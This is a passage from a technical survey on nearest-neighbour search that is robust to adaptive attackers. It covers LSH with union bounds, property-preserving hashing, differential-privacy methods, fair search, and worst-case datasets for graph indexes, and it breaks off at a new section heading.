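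At d = 300, the calculation with a quarter of the copies failing gives a requirement of about 2,300 copies. Far fewer are needed when the possible queries are known in advance. For example, 200 copies would be enough if every query had to come from a published list of a million strings.

The main result in Cherapanamjeri and Nelson's paper is a data structure that estimates the distance from a query to every stored point within a factor of 1 ± epsilon. It takes the median over several random projections, which compress each vector to about 1/epsilon² numbers. This takes about (n + d)/epsilon² steps instead of nd, but the time still grows in proportion to n, so the result does not provide fast search.

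Andoni and colleagues apply the union bound directly to LSH for binary vectors. They use about d times the usual number of tables, so any fixed query fails with probability at most 1/(100 × 2^d). With probability at least 0.99, the finished index has no false negatives for any of the 2^d possible queries. It takes about d × n^(1+rho) space, with rho = 1/(2c − 1).

The theorem also gives a query time of about d × n^rho, but reaching this speed slightly weakens the guarantee. Searching every table would take about d² × n^rho steps, so the faster version searches a fresh random sample of the tables for each query. Each search can miss with probability up to 1/n. With a million stored vectors, an attacker who submits a million queries might see one miss, although the same query would almost certainly succeed if repeated.

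The time bound has another weakness. Its proof uses a Chernoff bound to limit the number of far points in the query's buckets. A Chernoff bound requires independent events, but far points that are close to each other tend to land in the same buckets. A white-box attacker might therefore slow this index down, even though it has no false negatives when it searches every table. Copies with fixed time limits avoid this problem.

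### Rounding real-valued queries to a net

Embeddings have real-valued coordinates, so there are infinitely many possible queries and a union bound cannot cover them one by one. Andoni and colleagues therefore use a net, a finite set of points such that every relevant query lies within a small distance Delta of at least one of them. The index rounds each query to a nearby net point, so it only has to be correct for the net points.

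To allow for the rounding, the search looks for stored points within r + Delta of the marker and returns one within cr − Delta. Any neighbour within r of the query is within r + Delta of the marker, and any returned point is within cr of the query. The net only needs to cover a ball of radius r around each stored point, because a query outside all of these balls has no neighbour within r.

Rounding to a net reduces the approximation factor available to the underlying index from c to (cr − Delta)/(r + Delta). Andoni and colleagues set Delta = cr/10, which reduces c = 2 to 1.5 and raises the exponent rho from 0.14 to 0.29. With a million points, n^rho rises from about 7 to about 52. A finer net with Delta = r/100 would raise the exponent only to 0.15.

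A finer net has more markers, but the number of copies or tables grows only with the logarithm of the number of markers. At d = 768, each coordinate can take about 280 values on the coarser grid and 5,500 on the finer one, compared with 2 for binary vectors. The index therefore needs about 8 times as many copies for the coarser grid, and about 12 times as many for the finer one, as it would for binary vectors of the same length.

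As Andoni and colleagues acknowledge, the extra factor of d in memory makes these methods impractical in high dimensions, and each distance measure needs its own version. The argument also requires a known failure probability for each fixed query. Graph and cluster indexes lack one, so making thousands of copies of them would not give the same guarantee.

### Digests that are hard to fool

Cryptography offers a weaker guarantee, in which bad inputs exist but no one can feasibly compute them. Woodruff and Zhou describe an example from data streams. An algorithm with little memory cannot, in general, estimate a vector's length against an attacker who sees the algorithm's internal state, but it can make coarse estimates if that attacker also has limited computing power.

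Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions*, apply the idea to comparing two inputs. A property-preserving hash function compresses each input into a short digest. A public procedure then uses only the two digests to decide whether the inputs have a certain property, such as differing in at most t bits. The function is robust if an attacker who knows its full description and can choose both inputs has only a negligible chance of finding a pair for which the procedure gives the wrong answer.

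Boyle and colleagues also define weaker versions, in which the attacker sees only decisions, or decisions and digests. They prove that seeing decisions does not help the attacker if the property has a definite answer for every pair, because the decisions are almost always correct and the attacker could have worked them out without the function. Decisions can help if there is a gap in which either answer is acceptable, because answers in the gap can reveal the function's random choices. The adaptive attack on LSH uses such a gap, the distances between r and cr.

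Holmgren, Liu and colleagues, in *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing*, give a simple construction for deciding whether two strings differ in at most t bits. It combines an error-correcting code with a collision-resistant hash function g, for which no one can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The function g must also respect subtraction, so that g(x) − g(y) = g(x − y). The construction works as follows:

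1. The digest of x consists of Px and g(x), where P is the code's parity-check matrix.
2. To compare x and y, the procedure subtracts their digests, which gives P(x − y) and g(x − y).
3. The code's decoder lists every difference e with at most t nonzero entries for which Pe = P(x − y).
4. The procedure reports a match if some e in the list has g(e) = g(x − y).

If x and y differ in at most t bits, their true difference is in the list and the procedure always reports a match. If they differ in more than t bits, their true difference is not in the list, so a wrong match would require another difference with the same value of g. Finding one would break the collision-resistant function.

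For example, suppose x and y are seven-bit strings, t = 1, arithmetic is modulo 2, and column i of P is i in binary. If x and y differ only in position 5, then P(x − y) is 101, which is 5 in binary, so the decoder correctly lists position 5. If they differ in positions 1 and 4, the columns 001 and 100 also sum to 101, so the decoder lists position 5 again. This time the values of g differ, and the procedure reports no match.

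The known functions g use subtraction modulo a number larger than 2, so the differences have entries −1, 0 and 1. The code must therefore handle three symbols instead of two, which makes its part of the digest at most 1.58 times as long.

### Digest sizes and limits

In an earlier construction, Boyle and colleagues take many overlapping groups of bits and apply a collision-resistant function to each, so that close strings agree on most groups. This works only if there is a gap between the distance thresholds for "close" and "far".

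Fleischhacker and Simkin, in *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More*, were the first to remove the gap. They turn each string into a polynomial and divide one polynomial by the other, so the parts the strings share cancel. If the strings differ in only a few positions, a short list of values is enough to reconstruct the quotient. The procedure checks the result at a secret point, which the function's public description contains only in encrypted form.

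*Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) replaces the polynomials with a table of sums. Subtracting two tables leaves only the differences, which the procedure removes one at a time. A union bound shows that, with overwhelming probability, no small set of differences can block this process. The construction needs cryptography only to stop an attacker from making a sum of several items look like a single item.

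In the table below, s is a security parameter that sets how hard the function is to break, and it is often 128. The sizes omit constants, and the third row also omits logarithmic factors.

| Construction | Distance test | Digest size in bits | Assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyle and colleagues | with a gap | a chosen fraction of d | finding collisions in a standard hash function |
| Fleischhacker and Simkin | exact | t × s | a new problem in bilinear groups |
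| Fleischhacker and colleagues | exact | t × s² | a well-studied lattice problem |
| Holmgren and colleagues | exact | t × log d, plus one value of g | discrete logarithms or the same lattice problem |

Boyle and colleagues give a second construction under a new assumption. They also prove that some cryptographic assumption is unavoidable, because any robust function of this kind for a wide class of properties would yield a collision-resistant hash function.

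Holmgren and colleagues prove that, even without an attacker, a digest for the exact test needs at least log2 C(d, t) bits, where C(d, t) is the number of ways to choose t positions out of d. Suppose someone has the digest of x and a string y exactly t bits away from x. Flipping one bit of y changes the distance to t − 1 or t + 1, and the comparison procedure reveals which. Repeating this for every bit recovers x completely, so the digest must contain enough information to identify x among the C(d, t) strings at distance t from y.

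Boyle and colleagues prove that, for some properties, a property-preserving hash function cannot shorten its input by even one bit. Two such properties are whether two strings differ in more than half their positions and which of two numbers is larger.

The savings are therefore greatest for long inputs with few differences. For strings of a million bits and t = 100, a version of Holmgren and colleagues' construction that uses Reed-Solomon codes needs about 4,000 bits plus one value of g. Similarity search often uses much shorter strings. With 256 sign bits, vectors 20 degrees apart differ in about 28 positions, and the same version would need about 448 bits, more than the string itself. A system can instead store the 256 bits and compare them exactly.

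### Why the digests do not speed up search

A property-preserving hash function compares two digests at a time. In Boyle and colleagues' example, one authority looks up a suspect's face in another's database by comparing the face's digest with every digest stored there. Using digests saves memory and makes each comparison robust, but the number of comparisons still grows in proportion to n, the number of stored digests.

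An LSH index avoids this because it only looks up exact key matches. Robust digests of close strings usually differ, and only the comparison procedure can detect the match. Holmgren and colleagues describe LSH as the special case where this procedure only checks whether two digests are equal. Known lower bounds show that a single hash of this kind cannot have a negligible error rate, even for inputs fixed in advance, so it cannot be robust.

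A covering index could find candidates, and the system could then check their distances using robust digests instead of the full strings. An attacker could still slow the search, because the number of candidates would depend on the index.

Most embeddings are compared by angle or Euclidean distance, but these constructions work with Hamming distance. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) gives a construction for an asymmetric version of the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates). This construction is robust only against one-sided errors, and the paper leaves robust functions for the exact ℓ1 distance and for Euclidean distance as open problems.

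Even a perfect method for comparing embeddings would not protect the network that produces them. Holmgren and colleagues give the example of Apple's NeuralHash, which was designed to produce matching hashes for similar images. People found completely different images that it identified as similar.

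## Guarantees that rest on hiding the hash functions

A for-all guarantee needs about d times the usual memory because it holds even against an attacker who knows the hash functions. A service whose attackers see only search results may need less. The simplest protection is to build Q independent indexes and use each for a single query, so that no query depends on the hash functions used to answer it. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2025) note in *On Differential Privacy for Adaptively Solving Search Problems via Sketching* that this trick has already improved algorithms for convex optimisation. However, a service that expects a million queries would need a million indexes. To reuse each index many times, the service has to give answers that reveal very little about the hash functions.

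### Random seeds as private data

An index derives its hash functions from a seed, a string of random bits. Differential privacy normally protects people in a database by adding randomness to published statistics, so that changing one person's record barely affects what gets published. In *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020), Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues used it instead to protect the seeds of streaming algorithms, which process long sequences of data with little memory. The "database" is a list of seeds, one for each of L independent copies of the algorithm, and the stored vectors get no protection.

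The answers are (epsilon, delta)-differentially private if, for any two lists of seeds R and R′ that differ in one seed, and any set A of possible answers,

P(answers in A, given R) ≤ e^epsilon × P(answers in A, given R′) + delta.

With epsilon = 0.01 and a tiny delta, replacing one copy's seed changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.01. Someone who sees the answers therefore learns very little about any single copy.

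Suppose L copies of an LSH index hold the same data, and a service wants to report whether some stored point is close to the query. Andoni and colleagues use the following procedure for each query:

1. Sample k of the L copies at random.
2. Compute the share of them that find a point.
3. Add noise from a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential distribution) with scale 1/k.
4. Answer yes if the result is above 1/2.

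Changing one seed changes the share by at most 1/k, which is about the size of the noise, so the answer is private with epsilon = 1 with respect to the sampled copies. Each copy is rarely sampled, so epsilon is only 6k/L with respect to all L copies.

The privacy loss builds up over Q queries, but more slowly than Q. Each answer makes a particular seed look slightly more likely or slightly less likely, and these shifts partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. If each answer has a small loss e, the total is about e × sqrt(2Q ln(1/delta)). To keep the total at 0.01, the service needs about

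L = 600k × sqrt(2Q ln(1/delta))

copies, which is why the number of copies grows with the square root of Q.

A general theorem about differential privacy then shows that an attacker cannot use private answers to find a query that is unusually bad for these particular copies. If the whole sequence of answers is private with epsilon = 0.01, then with high probability the share of copies that are right on the chosen query is within 0.1 of the probability that a new copy would be right. So if a new copy is right 90% of the time, at least 80% of the L copies are right on every query the attacker picks. The answers are private whether or not the copies are right, so this reasoning is not circular.

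Sampling k = 40 ln(Q/f) copies per query is enough, where Q is the number of queries and f is the acceptable failure probability. At least 60% of the sampled copies are then right and the noise stays below 10 percentage points, so the result falls on the correct side of 1/2. For a million queries and f = 1%, k is about 740. The low-memory defence that Kapralov and colleagues tested had far fewer copies than such proofs require.

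For a numerical answer, such as an estimated distance, the service can return a private version of the median. Woodruff and Zhou state the general result that if an algorithm answers any fixed query correctly with probability 2/3, about sqrt(Q) copies of it can answer Q adaptive queries, up to logarithmic factors. These factors and the constants are so large that, in the calculation above, L is smaller than Q only once Q reaches the trillions.

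In *Dynamic Algorithms Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2021), Beimel, Kaplan and colleagues applied the method to graphs that change over time. They also describe problems that are trivial to solve against an oblivious attacker but, under certain assumptions, take much more computation time against an adaptive one. Nobody has proved a similar gap for near-neighbour search, and Andoni and colleagues list lower bounds as an open question.

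### Why a stored point is harder to return

A service can add a little noise to a distance, reporting 0.71 instead of 0.70, and still be close enough. A nearest-neighbour search must return an item from the collection, so it cannot return a stored photo with noise added. It also cannot return the coordinate-wise median of several stored vectors, because that median is usually not a stored vector.

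Returning a specific point also reveals more than a yes or no would. Suppose photos 3 and 7 are both within range. If flipping one bit of the query switches the answer from photo 7 to photo 3, that bit probably belongs to a key on which the query had matched photo 7, much as in the attack on an isolated point.

Combining several copies does not solve this by itself. Twenty copies can return twenty different correct photos, and the service still has to choose one without revealing which copies found it.

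### Counting how many copies find each point

Feng and colleagues make this choice by a noisy vote. For each query, the service:

1. samples l copies, each of which lists every point it finds within cr;
2. counts, for each of the n stored points, how many copies listed it;
3. adds random noise with an exponential distribution and a mean of 4 to every count, including the zeros;
4. takes the point with the highest total and returns it if it really is within cr of the query, or returns nothing otherwise.

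The procedure releases only the identity of one point, so the privacy loss per query does not grow with n. Because the procedure checks distance, noise can make it miss a match but cannot make it return a point that is too far away.

The vote works only if some real neighbour gets enough votes to beat the highest noise among all the other points. With a million stored points, every noise value stays below about 110 with probability 0.999999. Suppose at least three quarters of the l sampled copies find a point within cr and vote for it. If there are at most s such points, then by the pigeonhole principle one of them gets at least 3l/(4s) votes. For that to exceed 110, the service must sample about 150 copies if s = 1 and about 3,000 if s = 20.

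The pigeonhole step is conservative because the proof has to cover an index in which each copy stops early and lists only one neighbour, often a different one from the other copies. In practice, most copies might find the same few neighbours, and each of those would get many votes.

#### The limit on crowding

The guarantee therefore requires that no query has more than s stored points within cr. Feng and colleagues also give a version that depends only on the data, which requires that no stored point has more than s others within 2cr. Any two points within cr of the same query are within 2cr of each other, so under this condition at most s + 1 stored points can lie within cr of any query.

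Image collections can easily break this condition, for example when thousands of people repost the same picture with small edits. An attacker who can upload items could also break it on purpose by adding many that lie close together. Feng and colleagues suggest grouping close points into clusters and indexing only the cluster centres, which some search libraries already do for speed.

For bit strings under Hamming distance, the condition holds automatically with s = n^rho if 3d is at most n^(rho/(2cr)). In the default setting of the experiments by Kapralov and colleagues, which uses 300-bit strings, this would require more than 10^750 stored strings, but only about 10^90 different ones exist. Woodruff and Zhou state in their survey that the condition holds in the setting of Kapralov and colleagues' attack. Feng and colleagues correct this in the current version of their paper, explaining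 that the automatic result does not cover the attack's parameters, so the condition has to be an assumption about the dataset. The assumption is reasonable for this attack, which targets an isolated point and keeps its queries close to it, so s can be 1.

#### Drawing the noise quickly

Adding noise to all n counts would take about as many steps as checking every stored point. Feng and colleagues avoid this by drawing the largest of the n noise values directly. If u is a random number between 0 and 1, that value is

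−4 ln(1 − u^(1/n)).

Every stored point is equally likely to have the largest noise. If m of the n stored points have votes, the largest noise belongs to one of those m with probability m/n, and the winner must then be one of them. Otherwise, it belongs to a random point with no votes, which wins only if its noise exceeds the total of every point with votes. Either way, the service draws noise for the other points with votes, and draws it again if any value exceeds the maximum. The winner has the same probability distribution as if the service had drawn noise for every stored point. With a million stored points and 20 that have votes, this usually takes about 20 noise values instead of a million.

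The whole method uses about sqrt(Q) × s copies of the index and takes about s times as long per query as a single copy. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs less memory than keeping one copy per query only if s is below sqrt(Q), and less than a for-all index only if sqrt(Q) × s is below d.

### Fair search reveals nothing about the tables

Andoni and colleagues return stored points without adding noise by using fair near-neighbour search, in which every stored point within r of the query is equally likely to be returned. Har-Peled and Mahabadi, in *Near Neighbor* (2019), and Aumüller, Pagh and Silvestri, in *Fair Near Neighbor Search* (2019), defined the problem independently. They were concerned with fairness in the everyday sense, such as giving similar candidates an equal chance of being selected.

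A standard LSH index is not fair, because it is more likely to return a photo that shares a key with the query in 40 tables than one that shares a key in two. The index can correct this by picking a random entry from the matching buckets and discarding it if it is beyond r. If the entry is within r, the index accepts it with probability 1/k, where k is the number of matching buckets that contain it. Every photo within r that appears in at least one matching bucket then has the same chance of being returned.

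To make that very likely, the index needs more tables. With n^rho × ln(n²Q) tables, the probability that some point within r of a fixed query is missing from all the matching buckets is at most 1/(nQ). In the earlier example with a million vectors, where n^rho was about 63, a million adaptive queries would need about 2,600 tables. Memory grows with the logarithm of Q rather than with sqrt(Q).

#### Comparison with an ideal responder

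We can see why a fair index is robust by considering a responder that never uses the tables. It compares each query with every stored point and returns a random one of those within r of the query, or nothing if there are none.

Suppose the same attacker plays against the responder and against the index, and that both the responder and the index use the same fresh random numbers to choose from their lists. The two then give the same answer whenever their lists agree.

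1. The responder's answers do not depend on the tables, so neither do the queries that the attacker chooses after seeing them.
2. For each of these Q queries, the index's list therefore misses a point with probability at most 1/(nQ), as for any fixed query.
3. By the union bound, the probability that it misses a point on any of the Q queries is at most 1/n.
4. If it misses none, the index gives the same first answer as the responder, so the attacker chooses the same second query, and so on to the end.

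The index therefore answers all Q queries correctly with probability at least 1 − 1/n, or 0.999999 for a million points. Andoni and colleagues get the same bound by induction over the queries.

A complete list of the points within r would hide the tables just as well, because it also depends only on the query and the data. Feng and colleagues use this fact in a related problem. If every query has few points nearby, the number of copies they need grows only logarithmically with Q. They still need privacy because an attacker can query a crowded region, where each copy lists only some of the points and the copy's seed affects which ones.

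An attacker also gains nothing by repeating a query and averaging the answers, because this reveals only which points are within r, and the attacker in this model already knows that from the data. But users get a random point within r instead of the closest one. That is fine for a filter that only has to detect a match, but less useful for a search page.

#### Crowded surroundings slow it down

The query time is roughly d × (n^rho + D), where D is the number of points within cr divided by the number within r. It depends on D because the index has to find and discard the points that lie between r and cr. An attacker who chooses the dataset can place one point within r and 100,000 just outside it, so that the index discards about 100,000 candidates on average for each one it accepts.

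Different kinds of crowding slow fair search and the voting method. If 1,000 copies of a picture lie within r and nothing else lies within cr, then D = 1 and fair search is fast, but the voting method has s = 1,000, which multiplies both its memory and its query time.

Andoni and colleagues take the fair-search procedure they use from *Sampling a Near Neighbor in High Dimensions* (2021), by Aumüller, Har-Peled and colleagues. Andoni and colleagues combine LSH with differential privacy in two ways to get a time bound for every dataset.

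### Splitting the data into groups

A yes-or-no answer is easy to produce privately, so Andoni and colleagues turn the search into many yes-or-no questions. They divide the n stored points arbitrarily into groups of n^a points each, where a is between 0 and 1. Each group has its own private procedure, which must return yes if the group has a point within distance r of the query and no if it has none within cr. Either answer is acceptable if the closest point is in between. For each query, the service runs every group's procedure, then computes the distance to every point in one group with a yes answer and returns a point within cr.

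A group that contains a neighbour within r returns yes with high probability, and scanning it is then certain to find a neighbour. If a group returns yes but contains nothing within cr, the service wastes one scan and moves on to the next group that returned yes.

The group size is a compromise. There are n^(1−a) groups, and a question to each takes about (n^a)^rho steps, so asking all of them takes

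n^(1−a) × n^(a × rho) = n^(1 − a + a × rho)

steps, while scanning one group takes n^a. The total is smallest, up to a constant, when the two exponents are equal:

1 − a + a × rho = a, so a = 1/(2 − rho).

The query time is therefore about n^(1/(2−rho)), multiplied by d and logarithmic factors. With c = 2 and rho = 1/3, a = 0.6, so a million points form about 250 groups of 4,000. Before those factors, the questions and the scan each take about 4,000 steps, compared with about 100 for an ordinary LSH index.

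Each group needs about sqrt(Q) copies of a small LSH index, so the total memory is about sqrt(Q) × n^(2/(2−rho)). For c = 2, the exponent of n is 1.2, compared with 1.33 for one ordinary index, because smaller groups need fewer tables. The method makes no assumption about how crowded the data is, but its query time is at least sqrt(n), because either the number of groups or the size of each group is at least sqrt(n).

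*From Search to Decision* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), an earlier version of this work, arranged the yes-or-no questions in a binary search tree. It was efficient except on a narrow class of degenerate datasets. Using groups removes this exception but requires a full scan of at least one group.

### Searching between concentric circles

To get below sqrt(n), Andoni and colleagues return to fair search and look for a distance at which it is fast. They divide the space between distances r and cr from the query into k rings, with each boundary c^(1/k) times as far out as the one before. For c = 10 and k = 3, the boundaries are at r, 2.15r, 4.64r and 10r.

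Suppose a collection of a million points has the following numbers around a query:

| Distance from the query | Points within it | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | |
| 2.15r | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 4.64r | 900,000 | 18 |
| 10r | 1,000,000 | 1.1 |

Fair search with radius r would be slow because it would discard up to 50,000 points for every one it accepted. With radius 2.15r, it discards only about 17 for each one it accepts, and its answer is still well within the permitted distance of 10r from the query.

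If at least one point lies within r, some ring has a small enough ratio, at most n^(1/k). The product of the k ratios is the number of points within cr divided by the number within r, which is at most n. If every ratio were larger than n^(1/k), the product would be larger than n. For a million points and three rings, the bound is 100.

Using more rings reduces this ratio but makes each ring narrower, so LSH has to distinguish distances that are closer together. Within one ring, the approximation factor is c^(1/k) instead of c. The query time is about n^beta, again multiplied by d and logarithmic factors, where

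beta = the minimum over k of max{rho(c^(1/k)), 1/k}.

For Hamming distance, the best exponent is rho(c) = 1/(2c − 1). With c = 10 and three rings, each ring has a factor of 2.15 and a rho of 0.30, so the larger of rho and 1/3 is 1/3. Two rings would give 0.5 and four would give 0.39, so beta is 1/3.

With c = 4, Andoni and colleagues also print beta = 1/3, but their formula gives a different result. Three rings have a factor of 1.59 each and a rho of 0.46, while two rings give 0.5 and four give 0.55. The correct value is therefore about 0.46. The query-time exponents compare as follows:

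| c | Ordinary LSH | Groups | Rings | Number of rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 3 |

Rings improve on groups most at values of c that are too loose for most searches. For 256 sign bits and r = 28, or about 20 degrees, c = 4 allows results that differ in 112 positions, or about 79 degrees, and c = 10 allows any stored string. At c = 2, where results can be up to about 39 degrees away, rings reduce the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.55. Rings also take more memory. At c = 4, memory grows as n^1.46 with rings and n^1.08 with groups, multiplied in both cases by about sqrt(Q).

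#### Choosing a ring without revealing the tables

The service does not know in advance which ring is fast for a given query. It could try the rings in turn and stop any search that takes too long, as Andoni and colleagues do for fair search without an attacker. This would be risky with an adaptive attacker, because whether a search finishes in time depends partly on its hash functions, and the distance of the returned point can reveal which search finished.

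They therefore use differential privacy to choose the ring. Each ring has about sqrt(Q) test copies of the fair index, up to logarithmic factors, and one separate copy that produces answers. For each query, the service:

1. runs a random sample of the test copies for each ring, with a time limit;
2. computes the share that finish within the limit and adds Laplace noise;
3. chooses the first ring whose noisy share is at least 0.998, or returns nothing if there is none;
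4. runs the separate copy for that ring and returns its answer.

The noise protects the seeds of the test copies. The separate copy needs no noise because its answer is a uniformly random point within the ring's inner radius, which reveals nothing about that copy's tables.

The proof has a small gap. It requires a fast ring to finish within the time limit with probability at least 0.999, and it sets that limit at about four times the average time. The theorem it cites bounds only the average, so Markov's inequality guarantees a probability of only about 0.75. Raising the limit to 1,000 times the average would guarantee 0.999, which would make the constant much worse but leave beta unchanged.

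### Conditions on secrecy, updates and timing

All of these methods depend on the seeds staying secret. Andoni and colleagues allow an attacker with unlimited computing power, so their proofs need truly random bits. Software often generates its hash functions from a short seed instead. A 32-bit seed has only about 4 billion possible values, and an attacker with a copy of the data could rebuild the index with each value in turn until the answers match those of the real service. A long seed and a cryptographic random number generator would prevent this, but the guarantee would then also depend on the generator being secure.

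The voting, group and ring methods also need fresh random numbers for every query, to add noise and to choose which copies to sample. The fair index needs them only to choose among the points within r. If an attacker could predict that choice, the answers would no longer be uniformly random to the attacker, and the proof would fail.

Updates are a more practical problem. Andoni and colleagues allow additions and deletions only if the attacker fixes them in advance, but users of a public platform upload items after seeing search results. For fair search, the comparison with the ideal responder seems to cover these uploads too. The ideal responder does not use the hash tables, so uploads that depend on its answers are still independent of the hash functions. Andoni and colleagues do not claim this extension.

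Feng and colleagues give a version of the voting method for matching problems, such as pairing passengers with drivers. The index deletes each driver after returning them, so its updates depend on earlier answers. The guarantee covers these deletions, but not items that an attacker adds in response to an answer.

The service must also choose Q before it builds the index. Because an attacker can use many accounts, the service has to count the queries of all its users together. With fair search, the number of tables grows slowly with Q. In the example with 2,600 tables, increasing Q from a million to a trillion would require about 3,500 tables, a third more. For the same increase, the methods based on differential privacy would need at least 1,000 times as many copies. A service that reaches its limit can build new indexes with fresh seeds and restart the count.

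#### What response times reveal

In all of these proofs, the attacker sees only the answers, but a real attacker can also measure how long each query takes. In fair search, that time depends partly on how many distant points share the query's keys, so it leaks information about the hash functions. The voting method has the same weakness, because each copy's lookup time depends on its seed.

The group method is safer in that an attacker can learn from the timing which groups the service scans without learning much about the seeds, because the choice of groups depends only on the private yes-or-no answers. But the lookups that produce those answers also take varying amounts of time, and the proof does not cover that variation.

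The ring method protects information about which rings are fast. But its final step runs one copy to completion, and the attacker can time that copy. Andoni and colleagues also describe running several copies to make slow queries rare, but this does not hide how long each query takes.

A service could delay every answer until a fixed time has passed, which works well if almost all queries finish by then. The plain fair index has no useful time limit of this kind, because an attacker who controls the data can make D almost as large as n. Stopping long searches early would bring back false negatives, as it does for covering LSH, and whether a search finished before the cutoff would again depend on the hash functions.

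## What worst-case protection costs in memory and speed

The robust LSH methods need extra copies of the index or extra search time to provide their guarantees. Whether the guarantees justify this overhead depends partly on how badly a faster index, such as a proximity graph, performs in the worst case.

### Datasets that defeat proximity graphs

Indyk and Xu (2023), in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, built datasets on which popular graph indexes must search a fixed share of all points. They tested HNSW, NSG (which Alibaba uses) and Microsoft's DiskANN, using the developers' own code for each.

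The points lie in a plane. For a million points, they form one square grid of 800,000 and two of 100,000, plus a handful of answer points about 4,100 units from the query. One small grid is 6,000 units from the query and the other is about 10,800 away. When the software builds the graph, it links the answer points only to the farther small grid. The search reaches the closer small grid first, and every point there is nearer to the query than any point in the farther one, so the search goes through all 100,000 before it tries the link out of that grid.

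A graph search keeps a list of its best candidates so far, and a longer list makes the search take longer. On collections of 100,000 to 2 million points, DiskANN usually found none of the five nearest neighbours until the list was as long as 10% of the dataset. HNSW and NSG also needed lists of about that length for good recall on most dataset sizes. With lists that long, seven other graph indexes had an average recall between 0.02 and 0.42.

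This attack requires control of the data but not adaptive queries, because one query fixed in advance is enough. Indyk and Xu leave open whether someone could find equally bad queries for a real dataset.

#### The variant with a guarantee

DiskANN has a slow graph-building method that does come with a guarantee. For each vector v, the method links v to its nearest neighbour u, crosses out every vector that is more than alpha times closer to u than to v, and repeats with the nearest vector left until none remain. In the finished graph, for any given target, every other vector links either directly to the target or to a vector at least alpha times closer to the target.

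Suppose the query's nearest neighbour is at distance 1 and the search has reached a vector at distance x from the query. That vector is at most x + 1 from the neighbour, so one of its links leads to a vector within (x + 1)/alpha of the neighbour, and hence within (x + 1)/alpha + 1 of the query. With alpha = 2 and a start at distance 100, the upper bounds on the distance after each step are 51.5, 27.3, 15.1 and so on, approaching 3. In general, the bound approaches (alpha + 1)/(alpha − 1) times the nearest neighbour's distance. This bound holds for every query and involves no random choices, so even a white-box attacker cannot break it.

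The search is fast only if the data has a low doubling dimension, which is the smallest m for which 2^m balls of radius r can always cover the stored points inside a ball of radius 2r. The bound on the number of links per vector grows like (4 × alpha)^m. With alpha = 2 and m = 7, that is about 2.1 million, which is more links than a vector could have in a collection of a million, so the bound has no effect there.

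Building the graph is also very slow, taking about n³ operations for n points in the simplest version. Indyk and Xu's implementation needed several hundred hours for collections of more than 100,000 points. The slow version found the exact nearest neighbour in at most two steps on the dataset where the fast version failed.

#### Why better graphs cannot fix this in high dimensions

Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search* that no standard graph index can guarantee a search more than a constant factor faster than a full scan. Their dataset has n vectors at right angles to each other, with increasing lengths a1, a2, and so on. The squared distance between vectors i and j is ai² + aj², so the nearest neighbours of any vector are the others in order of length, shortest first. If the query is a stored vector, the search visits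 the others in the same order whichever vector it is, and gains no information about where to look. For three quarters of these queries, it has to compute at least n/4 distances.

The proof covers HNSW and any other method that only compares distances from the query to stored points, but it requires as many dimensions as points. For dimensions proportional to log n, Daliri and colleagues have a weaker result for searches that stop as soon as a step brings them no closer to the query. On random points, such a search can find every stored vector only if its starting point has nearly sqrt(n) links.

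LSH avoids the first bound because a hash function reads the query's coordinates directly. A graph can imitate this with Steiner points, which are artificial nodes that guide the search but are never returned. Comparing the query's distances to two well-placed Steiner points shows which side of a hyperplane it lies on, so a chain of such comparisons can compute an LSH key. Daliri and colleagues prove a query time of about n^(1/(c−1)) for this design. For a million points, that is about 100 steps at c = 4, but at c = 2 it is no faster than scanning every point. As in ordinary LSH, the guarantee is for a fixed query, so it does not cover adaptive attackers.

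A simple practical version, which has no worst-case guarantee, uses cluster centres as the extra nodes (Steiner points). On GloVe word embeddings, adding nodes equal to 5% of the dataset cut the number of distance computations by about 25% at the same recall for the single nearest neighbour.

### Hard queries from ordinary users

Graph indexes can also have low recall on non-adversarial queries. *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025) reports an HNSW search on MS MARCO, a collection of text passages, where recall averaged 0.97 but was below 0.9 for about 1,000 queries. *Towards Robustness* (2025) finds that indexes with the same average recall can differ widely on their worst queries, and proposes a separate measure for those queries.

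Tuning the index for its worst queries is harder than tuning it for the average. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) describes an attempt to tune HNSW so that at most 1% of 1,000 calibration queries had a recall below 0.99. Even with search lists of up to 4,096 entries, this worked in only 10 of 18 settings. In 5 of those 10, more than 1% of new test queries had a recall below 0.99, although some of these excesses were small enough that they could be due to chance.

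Many hard queries come from cross-modal search, where someone types text to find an image. Text and image embeddings occupy somewhat different regions, so a text query can be far from every stored image. *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Hua, Mo and colleagues, 2025) examines the links among the 100 stored vectors nearest to each query. When there are few links, a search that reaches one of these vectors often cannot reach the rest. In a collection of 10 million images, the nearest vectors were well connected for about 30% of text queries. Image queries generally did better, but for about 10% of them the nearest vectors had very few links to each other.

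One remedy is to add links around past queries that the graph handled poorly. At 99% recall, the repaired graph answered 1.78 to 6.88 times as many queries per second as HNSW on four cross-modal datasets. The gain was only about 10% on two image-only datasets, where hard queries are rare.

The repair helps future queries only if they resemble past ones. On the e-commerce platform that supplied one of the datasets, about 10% of the queries in a later period were far from the earlier ones, and an attacker can deliberately send queries like these. Hua and colleagues also prove that linking the stored vectors around every possible query is impractical. The Delaunay graph joins two stored vectors if the regions of queries closest to each of them touch. If the search graph lacks even one of these links, there is a query whose two nearest stored vectors are not linked to each other. In high dimensions,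 the Delaunay graph links nearly every pair of vectors. A missing link does not by itself make a search fail, but the proof shows that repairs cannot remove every weak spot.

### Fitting hash functions to the data with a guarantee for each query

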